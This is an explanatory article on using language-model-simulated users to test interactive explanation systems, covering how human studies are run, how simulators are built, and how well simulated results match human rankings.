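# Language-model-simulated users in tests of interactive explanation systems

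## What is an interactive explanation system, and how is it tested with people?

An interactive explanation system is a computer program that explains something through conversation. Often it explains why an AI model behaved as it did, such as why a bank's credit model turned down an applicant, but it can explain any topic. Research on these systems belongs to explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people. Researchers in this field often call the party that gives the explanation, here the program, the explainer. The person who receives it is the explainee, and the thing that needs explaining is the explanandum.

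The explainer responds to what the explainee says, so its explanations differ from person to person. A proper test therefore needs many people, each having a different conversation. This is slow, and researchers have begun to use language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) as explainees instead. It is not yet clear whether the results hold for real people, and judging that requires some understanding of how tests with real people work.

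### A refused loan, explained twice

Suppose a model refuses a woman's loan application, and the bank sends her a letter listing the factors that weighed most against her: a high balance on an old credit card, two late payments, and a short credit history. This is a fixed explanation, because the list is the same for every reader and doesn't change in response to what she thinks or asks. After reading it, she decides to close the old card.

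Now suppose she can write to the system first. She asks whether closing the card would help. The explainer runs the model again with the card closed and replies that the model would still reject her application, because losing her oldest account would shorten her credit history. It adds that paying off most of the balance would reverse the decision. She asks how much "most" is. Another applicant with an identical file might have asked whether his age played a part, and he would have gotten a different explanation of the same decision.

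*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine people about fixed explanations of a model's decision on a credit-card limit. Participants generally understood what an explanation contained, but when they wanted information it lacked, they often made up an assumption about how the explanation worked and drew an answer from it without noticing. Further explanations, whether on a dashboard or from an ordinary conversational explainer, did not reliably correct the mistake. In an online study with 316 participants, it helped when a conversational explainer pointed out why the current explanation could not support the inference and then supplied one that answered the question. Two conversational explainers can therefore leave people with quite different beliefs.

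TalkToModel, an early interactive explanation system, lets a person question a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories, such as diabetes or no diabetes) in ordinary English. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*. A language model translates each question into a small query language, a program runs the query on the classifier itself, and templates turn the result into a reply. For example, a user can ask what the classifier predicts for patients over 30, and what it would predict if their body mass index rose by ten. The reply is that it predicts diabetes for 53.2 per cent of them as they are, and for 69.9 per cent after the change. The system keeps track of which patients the conversation is about, so the user can ask a follow-up question about "these people".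 Its query language has no way to represent what the user already knows or has misunderstood.

### Agentic interpretability

That missing piece is central to a 2025 proposal from Google DeepMind, *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, in which the language model itself acts as the teacher. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues define a method as pursuing agentic interpretability if it takes the initiative in helping a person understand over several turns by forming and using a mental model of that person, which in turn lets the person form a better mental model of the language model.

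Kim and colleagues list three core properties. Proactive assistance means that the explainer offers clarifications nobody requested, or changes its approach when it infers that the user is lost. Multi-turn interaction means that understanding builds up over a long dialogue. The mutual mental model is the most demanding property, although remembering that the user has never heard of gravitational waves is enough to count. A more ambitious version is an explicit map of what the user has and has not understood. They concede that all this assumes a cooperative model. For a model that may be deceiving its users, they think methods that inspect its internals may be better.

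Interactive explanation systems are hard to test. An older explanation method might highlight the pixels that mattered most to an image classifier. Any two people can look at the same highlighted picture and debate it, but in a conversation, the person's replies are part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop", and they say it makes it exceptionally difficult to repeat tests, run controlled comparisons and isolate single variables.

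Comparing two explainers, A and B, is difficult because the explainee's messages depend on what the explainer has just written. A researcher cannot replay her messages to A in a conversation with B, since some would answer questions that B never asked. She also cannot talk to both about the same explanandum without carrying over what she learned from the first. Researchers therefore need a different group of people for each explainer, and differences between those people can affect the results. Kim and colleagues point out that even experts who attended the same school and work on the same project will prefer different routes to understanding. Language models add more variation, because a slight change in the wording of a message can change the reply substantially.

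*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) says that interactive explanation systems allow a combinatorial space of conversations, which is hard to benchmark systematically. It also warns that a language model's fluent account of its own reasoning may not match the computation that produced its output. A person can therefore be satisfied with an explanation and still misunderstand how the model reached its answer.

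### What researchers measure

Researchers can't directly observe an explainee's mental model, so they measure four kinds of outcome that it should affect: prediction of the explained model's behaviour, success in an end task, reliance on the system's advice, and self-reported understanding or trust.

The prediction outcome is usually called simulatability, which is how well an explainee can predict a model's outputs after receiving an explanation. The score is the share of test cases in which the explainee's guess matches what the model does, such as refusing a loan. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran two versions of the test. In forward simulation, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, guessed its output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations added, and guessed again. In counterfactual simulation, they saw an input,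 the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the model's output for an edited version of that input.

The controls matter as much as the procedure. Hase and Bansal kept the explained cases separate from the test cases because many explanations reveal the model's output. They also balanced cases the model got right against cases it got wrong, so that nobody could score well just by knowing the correct answer. With 32 undergraduates, more than 2,100 responses and five explanation methods, they found very few clear benefits. The largest was a gain of about 11 percentage points, from a baseline of about 71 per cent, for LIME (a method that fits a simple linear approximation to the model around one input) on tabular data. Other simulatability tests have been much smaller. *InterroLang* (2023) presents a dialogue system for explaining language-processing models, and its test had six participants,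 including four of the paper's authors.

An end task is something the person wanted to do anyway, such as debugging a model faster or playing better chess. Reliance is whether the person follows the system's advice. Ideally she follows it when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is called over-reliance. Researchers collect self-reports by asking participants about things like their understanding and trust. Participants in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reported that they understood an AI system's decisions better, and trusted it more, when they had explanations from a language model. The rise in perceived understanding statistically accounted for some of the rise in trust. Such ratings show what people believe about their understanding, and those beliefs may be wrong. Studies measure some of the four outcomes more often than others. Among the healthcare studies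 listed in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025), 29 measured trust, 23 measured task performance and two measured reliance.

This imbalance matters more because the outcomes often don't rise and fall together. In the experiments of *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants chose the best age to claim Social Security, the US state pension. Some got no explanation, some an empty one, and some an explanation they could act on. Those with actionable explanations did significantly better on objective measures of their mental model, yet participants rated the empty explanations as equally satisfying. Similarly, Hase and Bansal found that a combination of several methods received some of the best ratings without clearly improving participants' predictions.

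People can also do better with a system than their preference for it would suggest. Slack and colleagues had 13 machine-learning professionals use both TalkToModel and a point-and-click dashboard. Of the questions they completed, the professionals got 100 per cent right with TalkToModel and 62.5 per cent right with the dashboard, but just over half said they would be more likely to use TalkToModel in future. Some said they would rather look at the data themselves.

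People can rate an explanation highly because it feels complete, even if it contains nothing useful. Measures of prediction and reliance can also disagree, because someone who can predict a model's output may still not know whether it is correct. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that explanations in the form of rules or examples often made people rely more on an AI's predictions, including incorrect ones, without significantly improving task performance. The choice of outcome can also determine which explanation method appears best. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) cites a comparison of three ways to highlight the important parts of an image, in which self-reports, objective tasks and automatic metrics disagreed on which was best. A simulated explainee that matches people on one outcome may therefore fail to match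 them on the others, so each outcome needs its own check.

### One human study from start to finish

*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, SIGDIAL 2025) reports the study closest to what a simulation would have to replace. The study examined whether a language model can build an explanation together with the explainee. To do this, the model has to check what the explainee currently understands (monitoring) and adjust the explanation to fit (scaffolding).

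Fichtel and colleagues recruited fluent English speakers through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, and required at least 500 earlier submissions with an approval rate of at least 95 per cent. Participants earned at least £6 for up to half an hour, with a £1.50 bonus for those who showed real interest in learning. Each was assigned one of three topics: the board game Quarto and its rules, the formation of black holes, or the human sleep cycle. The researchers wanted topics that were unfamiliar to most people, simple enough to grasp in a short chat but too complex to master in one, and common enough for an ordinary language model to explain. None of the topics is an AI model's decision, so the study gives direct evidence about explanation dialogues but only indirect evidence about explaining AI.

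The explainer was Llama 3.1, an open-weight language model with 70 billion parameters, in two versions. The base version was given a one-sentence instruction to explain a topic. The enhanced version was told to monitor and scaffold, and was given definitions of both. Participants could chat for up to 15 minutes and aimed to learn enough to feel confident explaining the topic to someone else. The researchers deliberately did not tell them who or what they were chatting with. In an earlier trial run with 28 people who knew they were talking to a chatbot, one treated its long answers as something nobody could change, and another blamed themselves for not learning.

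Participants completed five questionnaires. Before the discussion, they rated their knowledge of the topic and their motivation. Afterwards, they rated both again, judged 14 statements true or false (one was that everyone needs the same amount of sleep), answered five multiple-choice questions that tested whether they could apply what they had learned, and rated how much the explainer had adapted to them. Of the 300 people who finished, the researchers excluded 23 who had not discussed their assigned topic, leaving 277.

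| Average over the three topics | Base explainer | Enhanced explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | 12 min 26 s | 13 min 25 s |
| Messages from the explainee | 8.2 | 9.3 |
| Sentences per explainer reply | 17.8 | 12.0 |
| Self-rated comprehension, before and after (1 to 5) | 2.4, then 3.7 | 2.5, then 3.8 |
| True-or-false statements correct | 75.1% | 74.6% |
| Application questions correct | 67.0% | 69.5% |
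| Rating of the explainer as co-constructive (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 4.1 |

The enhanced explainer held significantly longer conversations with shorter replies, and participants rated it significantly higher for co-construction, but on average they understood no more. Scores on the true-or-false statements varied more with the enhanced explainer, with more people doing very well and more doing badly, so the averages may hide differences between participants. Among those who used the enhanced explainer, participants who did more of the explaining themselves scored slightly higher, but the correlation was weak (a Kendall's τ of 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement in rank).

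Fichtel and colleagues gave the objective tests only after the conversation, because testing beforehand would have revealed the questions, and a before-and-after comparison would have needed two questionnaires of equal difficulty. Guessing alone gets half of the true-or-false statements right, and it is unknown how much of the difference between that and 75 per cent came from the conversation and how much from what participants already knew. The study can therefore be used to compare the two explainers, but not to measure how much either one taught.

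Simulated users replacing these 277 people would have to reproduce the better ratings, the unchanged scores and the kinds of conversations people had. For example, after a long first answer about black holes, one participant asked to take it "bit by bit". Another ignored the explainer's question about Quarto strategy and asked one of their own.

### The case for a stand-in

The 300 participants were paid £6 each, so comparing two prompts on one model cost at least £1,800 before bonuses. Testing a third prompt would require new participants. Other kinds of explanation can be tested more cheaply. Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), describe two kinds of evaluation that need people and a third, "functionally-grounded" evaluation, that uses automatic measures instead. Kim and colleagues think a conversational method can't easily be evaluated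 this way, because without a human taking part there is hardly a method to evaluate.

Kim and colleagues suggest letting language models take the human's turns while a method is under development, which they believe will give a useful signal that is relatively fast and inexpensive. They say that language models can stand in for people only "to some extent", that end-task measures such as faster debugging "remain critical", and that the eventual goal is still to teach real humans. They report no experiment that tests whether the signal is useful. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that researchers have already begun using language models in place of people in simulatability studies.

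## How is a simulated explainee built, and what does it measure?

A simulated explainee is a language model that takes the explainee's turns in a conversation and then answers the test questions a human participant would answer. At each turn, it receives the conversation so far, usually with a description of the person it is playing, and writes the next message. *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a probability distribution, P(uₜ | Cₜ₋₁, Ψ), where uₜ is the next message, Cₜ₋₁ is the conversation up to that point, and Ψ is any information the researcher has supplied about the user, such as their age or knowledge of the subject.

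### One simulated session

To simulate the applicant whose loan the bank's model refused, a researcher starts by writing a profile of her prior knowledge, goal and style. The researcher might write that she knows late payments count against her, wrongly believes that closing an old credit card always helps, wants to find out what to change before she applies again, and writes short messages without technical terms.

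Ahmad, Hillmann and Möller (2025) used two OpenAI models to generate profiles of this kind to test a task-oriented dialogue system, which helps users with practical tasks such as making a booking. The profiles varied in demographics, goals, conversational style and initial knowledge. In tutoring, some researchers specify the simulated learner's knowledge more tightly. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) describes simulated pupils on whom teachers can practise. Each pupil is given a way of reasoning and misconceptions to maintain throughout the lesson, but the pupils sometimes reveal knowledge they shouldn't have.

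A profile can also contain too much detail. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) gave a simulator a complete specification of what the user wanted, and it repeated the specification back. When they gave it no goal, they couldn't direct it towards a task. They settled on a summary of the user's overall aim that left out the details.

The simulated applicant next takes a test before the conversation, in which it might predict the credit model's decisions on 20 other applications. Fichtel and colleagues did not pretest their human participants, but a simulator can take this test in a separate session, and the researcher can begin the conversation with a fresh copy that has never seen the questions. The researcher can also send identical copies of the applicant to explainer A and explainer B, which is impossible with real people.

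Shi, Liang and Xu (2025), in *EducationQ*, set out the whole loop for tutoring, with 14 language models as teachers and 1,498 difficult exam questions as the material. They told the student, Llama 3.1 70B, to voice its thoughts and uncertainties, but didn't ask it to pretend ignorance, because it got only 47.7 per cent of the questions right unaided. Its gaps in knowledge were therefore real, although they may not resemble a human student's.

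The student first saw each question with its multiple-choice options, answered alone and showed its reasoning. The teacher received the question, the student's response and whether the answer was right, but never saw the options, so it couldn't name the correct one. After five rounds of conversation, the student answered again without having learned whether its first answer was right.

The loan study would need similar barriers. If the simulated applicant could see the 20 test cases during the conversation, it could ask the explainer for the answer to each one. Its score would then provide little evidence of whether it could predict the credit model's behaviour in cases the explainer hadn't explained.

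The researcher also needs a rule for when to stop, and the simplest is a fixed number of rounds. Shi and colleagues tried ten rounds with shorter student replies, which cost more and worked no better than five. A tight limit can disadvantage an explainer that starts by asking what the user already knows, since that takes up a round.

The alternative is to let the simulated user decide when to end the conversation, but models trained as assistants are bad at this. Naous and colleagues tested whether simulators could recognise where real users had ended their conversations. They used the F1 score, which here runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both missed and premature endings. GPT-4o scored 1.4, while a model they had trained on real users' messages scored 63.5.

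After the conversation, the simulated explainee takes the test again. Fichtel and colleagues treat understanding as comprehension (conceptual knowledge) and enabledness (the ability to use it). A good test for the loan applicant would therefore cover both which factors the credit model uses and what she would have to change to reverse the decision.

The conversation leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a simulated explainee doesn't learn as a person does. In Shi and colleagues' second test, the student's prompt included its earlier reasoning and the entire dialogue. A human participant has to remember the explanation, so simulated gains may be especially misleading for long, detailed explanations.

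One session gives one pair of scores, so the researcher repeats the procedure over many profiles and averages the results. Each profile also needs several runs, because a language model's replies vary. Extra runs reduce the effect of that variation but don't add new kinds of user, so running ten profiles 50 times each still tests only ten simulated users.

Averages can also hide harm. Shi and colleagues divided the number of questions on which teaching made the student worse by the number on which it helped. When Mistral Nemo, a small model, taught another copy of itself, the average gain was zero and this ratio was one, meaning that the teaching spoiled as many answers as it corrected.

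### Explainees and judges

A judge model rates a finished conversation or explanation without taking part in it. Researchers often use one alongside a simulated user, and the same language model can serve as either, but the two roles produce different kinds of evidence.

A simulated explainee can take the same tests as a human participant, producing scores for measures such as simulatability or success in an end task. It also shapes the conversation through the questions it asks. If it never asks the question that would expose a weak explainer, later analysis cannot show how the explainer would have answered.

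A judge model can rate features visible in a transcript, such as whether the explainer checked the user's understanding, including in conversations with real people. It can't measure learning, because nothing it does corresponds to knowing less before the conversation and more afterwards. Correctness is harder for it to rate than visible features. If its prompt doesn't include how the credit model behaves, it may give a fluent but false explanation a high score. A prediction test marked against the credit model's real outputs is more likely to reveal the error.

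Shi and colleagues used both methods. A separate judge model rated the teaching on 17 dimensions, including questioning and feedback, and human education experts agreed with its analysis 78 per cent of the time. This agreement is evidence about the judge, but it doesn't show whether human students would have gained as much from the same teachers.

A simulated explainee can also rate its satisfaction in character, providing the kind of self-report used in human studies. *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (2026) compared such ratings with those of real learners who had received feedback on high-school biology questions. The models had limited success in reproducing the learners' ratings, both for the group and for individuals.

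### Three ways to make the simulator

The cheapest simulator is an ordinary chatbot with a plain role instruction, such as "You are a user chatting with an AI assistant". It needs no data about users and solves the problem of cost, as intended. Ni and colleagues call this general user simulation because the model is supposed to represent an average person with no distinguishing characteristics.

Developers have trained these models to be assistants, which can make it hard for them to stay in the user's role. Naous and colleagues tested this with conversations in which the user asked a multiple-choice question and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked for the answer. A simulated user should not supply it. GPT-4o stayed in role in only 39 per cent of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 80 per cent, so a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulator.

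Profile conditioning gives the model a description of one user's knowledge, goals and way of writing, to make simulated users less alike. Researchers can invent these profiles or base them on records. Invented profiles are much easier to produce, but the mix of users may not match the real population. *Who Am I?* (2026) builds student profiles from earlier answers and tutoring dialogues, to capture what each student knows and how they tend to behave. In the biology study, information about individual learners helped predict their ratings, but the predictions were still limited.

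Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, is meant to replace the assistant's habits with those of real users. Naous and colleagues used 343,951 conversations between people and ChatGPT to train a model to predict the user's next message instead of the chatbot's, and to produce a special marker when the user would end the conversation. Training the version with eight billion parameters took about nine and a half days on four graphics processors. Starting from a base model, which has not had assistant training, worked better than starting from a finished assistant.

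Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, tried all three methods on the same online chats between middle-school pupils and human maths tutors. At each point in a chat, the simulator wrote the pupil's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the pupil had actually written.

| | Role instruction (GPT-4.1) | Personality profile added (GPT-4.1) | Fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model |
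|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of move as the pupil, such as answering or asking for information | 50% | 53% | 67% |
| Same error, where the pupil made one | 2% | 3% | 7% |

The profile had an unfair advantage, because another model had inferred the pupil's personality from the conversation under test. But it described only broad traits such as extraversion, not mathematical knowledge. When Scarlatos and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a summary of the pupil's behaviour that revealed the errors themselves, it still reproduced only 19 per cent of them. Training the fine-tuned model further towards replies that scored well on their measures raised the match in moves by less than two percentage points.

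These results come from tutoring, and fine-tuning a simulated explainee would require explanation dialogues with real people. Scarlatos and colleagues trained on 1,147 chats, about four times the number of participants in Fichtel and colleagues' final analysis. A model trained on general chatbot users can learn to write and end a conversation like a person, but it won't necessarily ask what someone trying to understand a credit decision would ask. Prompts remain common for practical reasons, and *ParaStudent* (2025), which compares fine-tuned and prompted simulations of programming students, observes that much of the earlier work in that area relied on them.

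### The provenance framework

*Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (Kalo, Guha and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to explaining AI. Provenance is a record of where a system's data came from and how the system processed it. The explainer is a chatbot with such a record in its prompt. It explains the output of a model that learns to describe a category from examples and counterexamples. For the category "Oscar-winning actor", the examples included Meryl Streep and Leonardo DiCaprio, and the counterexamples included Keanu Reeves.

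One language model played the user, and a separate one judged the conversation. Kalo and colleagues wrote six personas, including an AI engineer, a business strategist and a "data skeptic", and used ten categories. Each conversation lasted three turns. In one, the skeptic asked how the system handled an actor who had been nominated for an Oscar but hadn't won, and then asked about one who had won an Oscar for something other than acting. The explainer replied that its record didn't cover the second case.

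The judge then scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on seven criteria: clarity, depth, correctness, relevance, suitability for the persona, transparency and engagement. Across the personas, average scores ranged from 4.2 to 5.0 for correctness and from 3.2 to 4.0 for engagement. The sceptic's conversations scored high on nearly every criterion, and the business strategist's scored lowest on most.

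Nobody checked these scores against human ratings. Kalo and colleagues describe the personas as broad indications of a role, not necessarily substitutes for human behaviour, and leave to future work whether the scores correlate with success in real applications. The personas took no test before or after, so the experiment didn't measure whether anyone would understand the system better. It also had only one explainer, and a 4.8 for correctness is hard to interpret without knowing how the same judge would score a worse one.

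### A cheap first test from Tilburg

In *Leveraging Large Language Models as Simulated Users* (2024), Jan de Wit of Tilburg University used ChatGPT to try out rule-based conversations, in which a designer writes the program's lines and branches in advance. The study dealt with such conversations in general rather than with explanations of AI. De Wit aimed to find common usability problems cheaply before asking real users to try the program.

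De Wit judged that ChatGPT played the user well, even when the scenario required some background knowledge, and that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5. For example, GPT-4 returned only the option it picked from a menu, whereas GPT-3.5 sometimes reworded the option or added text. These findings are preliminary and based on de Wit's own experience with the method. He left a structured comparison with real users to later work, along with automatic measures such as the number of turns needed to reach a goal.

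Realism matters less for finding faults than for measuring learning. If a simulated user gets stuck because the designer forgot to write a branch, that is a fault in the system, however realistic the simulated user is. But the simulation doesn't show how many real users would run into it.

### Simulated users before chatbots

The idea of simulating participants in explanation studies predates the use of chatbots for it. *Simulated User Studies for Explanation Evaluation*, a 2021 workshop paper, proposed Simulated User Evaluations, in which an algorithm does the participant's task. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) developed this into a general method, SimEvals, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a small machine-learning model on the information a participant would see, such as a loan application and its explanation, together with the correct answers,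 and then test it on new cases. If the model does better with one type of explanation than another, the first type probably contains more information useful for the task.

Chen and colleagues designed SimEvals to help choose which explanations to include in a human study. They warn against using the model's accuracy to predict human accuracy, and advise researchers to look only at statistically significant differences between explanations. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) applied the method to fraud detection, where it supported the finding of a study with real users that no type of explanation was better than none. The simulated participant in SimEvals doesn't converse, so the method can't test an explainer that responds to questions.

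### Levels, contrasts and rankings

Suppose the researcher tests explainers A and B with the same 100 simulated loan applicants, half of them novices and half with some knowledge of credit scoring. The table shows the percentage of credit decisions the applicants predict correctly, using invented numbers.

| | Before | After | Learning gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, novices | 40 | 72 | 32 |
| A, informed applicants | 60 | 70 | 10 |
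| **A, everyone** | **50** | **71** | **21** |
| B, novices | 40 | 54 | 14 |
| B, informed applicants | 60 | 76 | 16 |
| **B, everyone** | **50** | **65** | **15** |

The learning gain is the score after the explanation minus the score before it. A level is the value of an outcome for one explainer. Here the levels are gains of 21 percentage points for A and 15 for B. The contrast is the difference between the two levels, which is 6 points in A's favour. The ranking is the order of the explainers, with A ahead of B.

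The ranking of A and B depends on how many of the simulated applicants are informed. If 80 per cent were informed instead of half, the average gain would be 14.4 points with A and 15.6 with B, and the ranking would reverse. The researcher chose the even split when writing the profiles, and the simulation cannot show that this choice was right.

Suppose real people, in the same even mix, gain 12 points with A and 8 with B. The simulation has overstated the levels by 9 and 7 points. The simulated contrast equals the real contrast plus the difference between those errors: 4 + (9 − 7) = 6. A simulator that overstated both gains by the same amount would get the contrast exactly right. Even small errors in the levels can reverse the ranking. If the real gains were 12 and 11, and the simulated ones 11 and 12, each level would be off by only one point, but the simulation would rank B above A.

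An assistant's score can change a lot with the choice of simulator. Naous and colleagues had simulated users bring maths and programming tasks to the same GPT-4o assistant, which scored 74.6 per cent with GPT-4o as the user and 57.4 per cent with their fine-tuned model as the user. They regard the lower score as more realistic, but they compared only simulators, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what real users would get.

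Shi and colleagues, for example, repeated part of their tutoring experiment with different models as the student, using 198 especially hard science questions. The learning gains changed but kept the same ranking. The table shows them in percentage points.

| Student | Taught by Llama 3.1 70B | Taught by Qwen 2.5 72B | Taught by Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.6 | 8.1 | 4.6 |
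| Qwen 2.5 72B | 8.6 | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 7.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |

The gain from Llama's teaching fell by almost half when Mistral Nemo replaced Llama as the student, but the teachers ranked in the same order with all three students. The gap between Llama and Qwen as teachers stayed between 4.0 and 4.6 points, or eight to nine questions out of 198. Because that gap is small and all three students were language models, the teachers might rank differently with human students.

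## Do simulated participants reproduce human studies of fixed explanations?

Simulated participants are easiest to compare with real ones when explanations are fixed. Everyone receives the same text, so a researcher can give a language model the tasks from a published human study and check whether the results agree. In the few studies that have tried this, the models usually ranked explanations in roughly the same order as people did. They were less reliable at reproducing how much an explanation helped, and their rankings were also unreliable when the human results were close together.

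### Seven models repeat a drink-driving study

In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (2024), Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues repeated an experiment that Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne had published a year earlier. Celar and Byrne compared two kinds of explanation for an app's decisions. A causal explanation gives the reason for a decision, for example that a man is over the drink-driving limit because he drank five units. A counterfactual explanation describes what would have changed the decision, for example that he would have been under the limit if he had drunk two.

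They also varied how familiar the topic was. In the familiar version, the app judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. In the unfamiliar version, it judged whether a chemical was safe, using details such as its pH and the length of exposure. With two kinds of explanation and two topics, the study had four conditions (a 2 by 2 design).

Participants first saw 16 cases with the app's decision and an explanation, and rated how helpful each explanation was. They then predicted the app's decision in 16 new cases and said how confident they were. For each of the three measures (helpfulness, accuracy and confidence), the analysis tested whether familiarity made a difference, whether the kind of explanation did, and whether the effect of one depended on the other, which gives nine conclusions for a simulation to match.

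Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave the same tasks to seven language models: two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2, two Mistral models, and GPT-4o mini. Newer models have since superseded all of them. The best two, GPT-4o mini and the larger Qwen, matched six of the nine conclusions. Every model did best on prediction and worst on confidence. The larger Qwen matched all three conclusions on prediction. The smaller Llama matched people more closely than the larger one.

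Matching six out of nine conclusions is a modest result, because a simulator can match some by luck. GPT-4o mini's answers only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test, and Bombassei De Bona and colleagues advise against drawing strong conclusions from those answers. The better evidence therefore comes from a single model, Qwen 2 72B.

They distinguish between two kinds of match. General alignment means reaching the same conclusion as the human study, such as that people find one kind of explanation more helpful than the other. Absolute alignment means giving the same answers, such as an average helpfulness rating of 4 out of 5. On the prediction task, Qwen showed general but not absolute alignment. It matched all three conclusions, but its accuracy differed noticeably from people's, especially for the unfamiliar chemicals, and its confidence ratings differed even more.

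The results also depended on how the researchers ran the models. In one setting, a model kept its earlier questions and answers in its prompt, as a stand-in for a participant's memory. In the other, it handled each task separately, with the 16 cases from the first part as worked examples for the predictions. Models with memory varied more from test to test but tended to agree better with people.

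The researchers also compared treating each run of the model as a different participant with averaging several runs to make one. Averaging improved the match in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and memory setting, and left the other three unchanged. The improvement may come more from the statistics than from the models, because the test compares the difference between conditions with the variation among participants, and averaging removes some of that variation. Without human results for comparison, a researcher wouldn't know which method to choose.

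Bombassei De Bona and colleagues acknowledge that they repeated only one study, with two similar kinds of explanation, and that its tasks or results may have been in the models' training data. In the drink-driving half of the study, the models may also have been able to predict the app's decisions without using the explanations, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about alcohol limits.

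### How a simulator can be wrong and still get the order right

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, give a condition under which a simulator with inaccurate scores will still rank two explanations correctly. It builds on the sum from the invented loan study, where the simulated contrast was the human contrast plus the difference between the simulator's errors. With h_A and h_B for people's average scores with explanations A and B, and e_A and e_B for the simulator's errors, the sum becomes:

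simulated contrast = (h_A − h_B) + (e_A − e_B)

If people do better with A than with B, and the simulation's errors for A and B differ by less than people's scores do, the errors can't reverse the order, so simulated participants will also do better with A.

In one of the human studies that Kenny and colleagues use, Greta Warren and colleagues taught people about blood alcohol using counterfactual explanations, causal explanations or none, and then tested them on new cases. The first column below shows the percentage of correct answers. The other two columns show results for two invented simulators. The first scores 20 points too high in every condition. The second scores 17 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 20 points too high otherwise.

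| | People | Simulator with a constant error | Simulator with an uneven error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanations | 63.6 | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| Causal explanations | 61.4 | 81.4 | 81.4 |
| No explanation | 59.0 | 79.0 | 79.0 |

The simulator with the constant error misjudges how well people do by 20 points, but it gets every contrast exactly right because the error cancels. The other simulator is slightly more accurate overall, yet it wrongly ranks causal explanations first because its errors for the two kinds of explanation differ by 3 points, more than the 2.2 points separating them in people.

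The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the order also stays the same if the simulator's errors exaggerate A's advantage, however much the errors differ between A and B. Errors that favour B can change the order, and they can arise if B suits language models better than people. A simulator that ignores explanations scores the same with A and B, so the difference in its errors exactly cancels the human contrast and leaves a tie.

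Errors may well be similar across conditions when they have a common cause. For instance, a model that is better than people at arithmetic may gain about as much from that skill with one explanation as with another. But the researcher can't confirm this from the simulation, because calculating e_A and e_B requires the human scores that the simulation was meant to replace. She can, however, use earlier studies to estimate how much people's scores are likely to differ between conditions. A simulator has much more room for error if that difference is usually 20 points than if it is two.

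### Five human studies and 14 models

Kenny and colleagues then tested how well the order holds. They adapted five published human studies for 14 models that accept images and text, ranging from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.8 Opus. The studies cover five purposes an explanation might serve.

The first is Warren and colleagues' teaching study. The second, by Valerie Chen and colleagues, tested whether explanations help people use an AI's advice when judging if someone earns more than $50,000 a year. People did best when they saw similar past cases. When they saw a list of the features that influenced the AI, they did slightly worse than with no AI.

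In the third, 70 healthcare professionals tried to improve a model by editing its training data. They used a dashboard that explained the data, one that explained the model, or one that did both, and the combined dashboard worked best. In the fourth, from 2000, people read why a website had recommended a film and said how likely they were to see it. In the fifth, people in Japan were given a refused loan application and said how willing they would be to make various changes to get it approved.

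Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The table's third column gives the number of models whose correlation was above zero. The fourth gives the number whose 95 per cent interval was entirely above zero. This interval measures how much the correlation might change with a different sample of the model's answers.

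| Study | Compared | Models above zero | Interval entirely above zero | Average correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film recommendations | 6 explanations | 14 of 14 | 13 | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) |
| Teaching | 3 conditions | 13 of 14 | 11 | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) |
| Using AI advice | 3 conditions | 14 of 14 | 8 | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) |
| Improving a model | 3 dashboards | 12 of 14 | 5 | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) |
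| Changes after a refused loan | 200 plans | 14 of 14 | 14 | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) |
| All five | | 14 of 14 | 13 | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.67) |

These figures are encouraging, but the correlations are easy to overrate because three conditions can appear in only six orders. If there are no ties, one of those orders gives a correlation of 1 and two give 0.5, so a simulator that ranked the conditions at random would score at least 0.5 half the time. Eight models got the order in the teaching study exactly right, which is far more than we would expect by chance if the models were independent. But they probably aren't, since language models are trained on much of the same text.

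The film study is a harder test because it has six explanations to rank. People rated one of them much lower than the other five, at an average of 3.94 out of 7 compared with 4.93 to 5.25. The original materials no longer exist, so Kenny and colleagues used only the six explanations, out of 21, that the published paper describes in enough detail.

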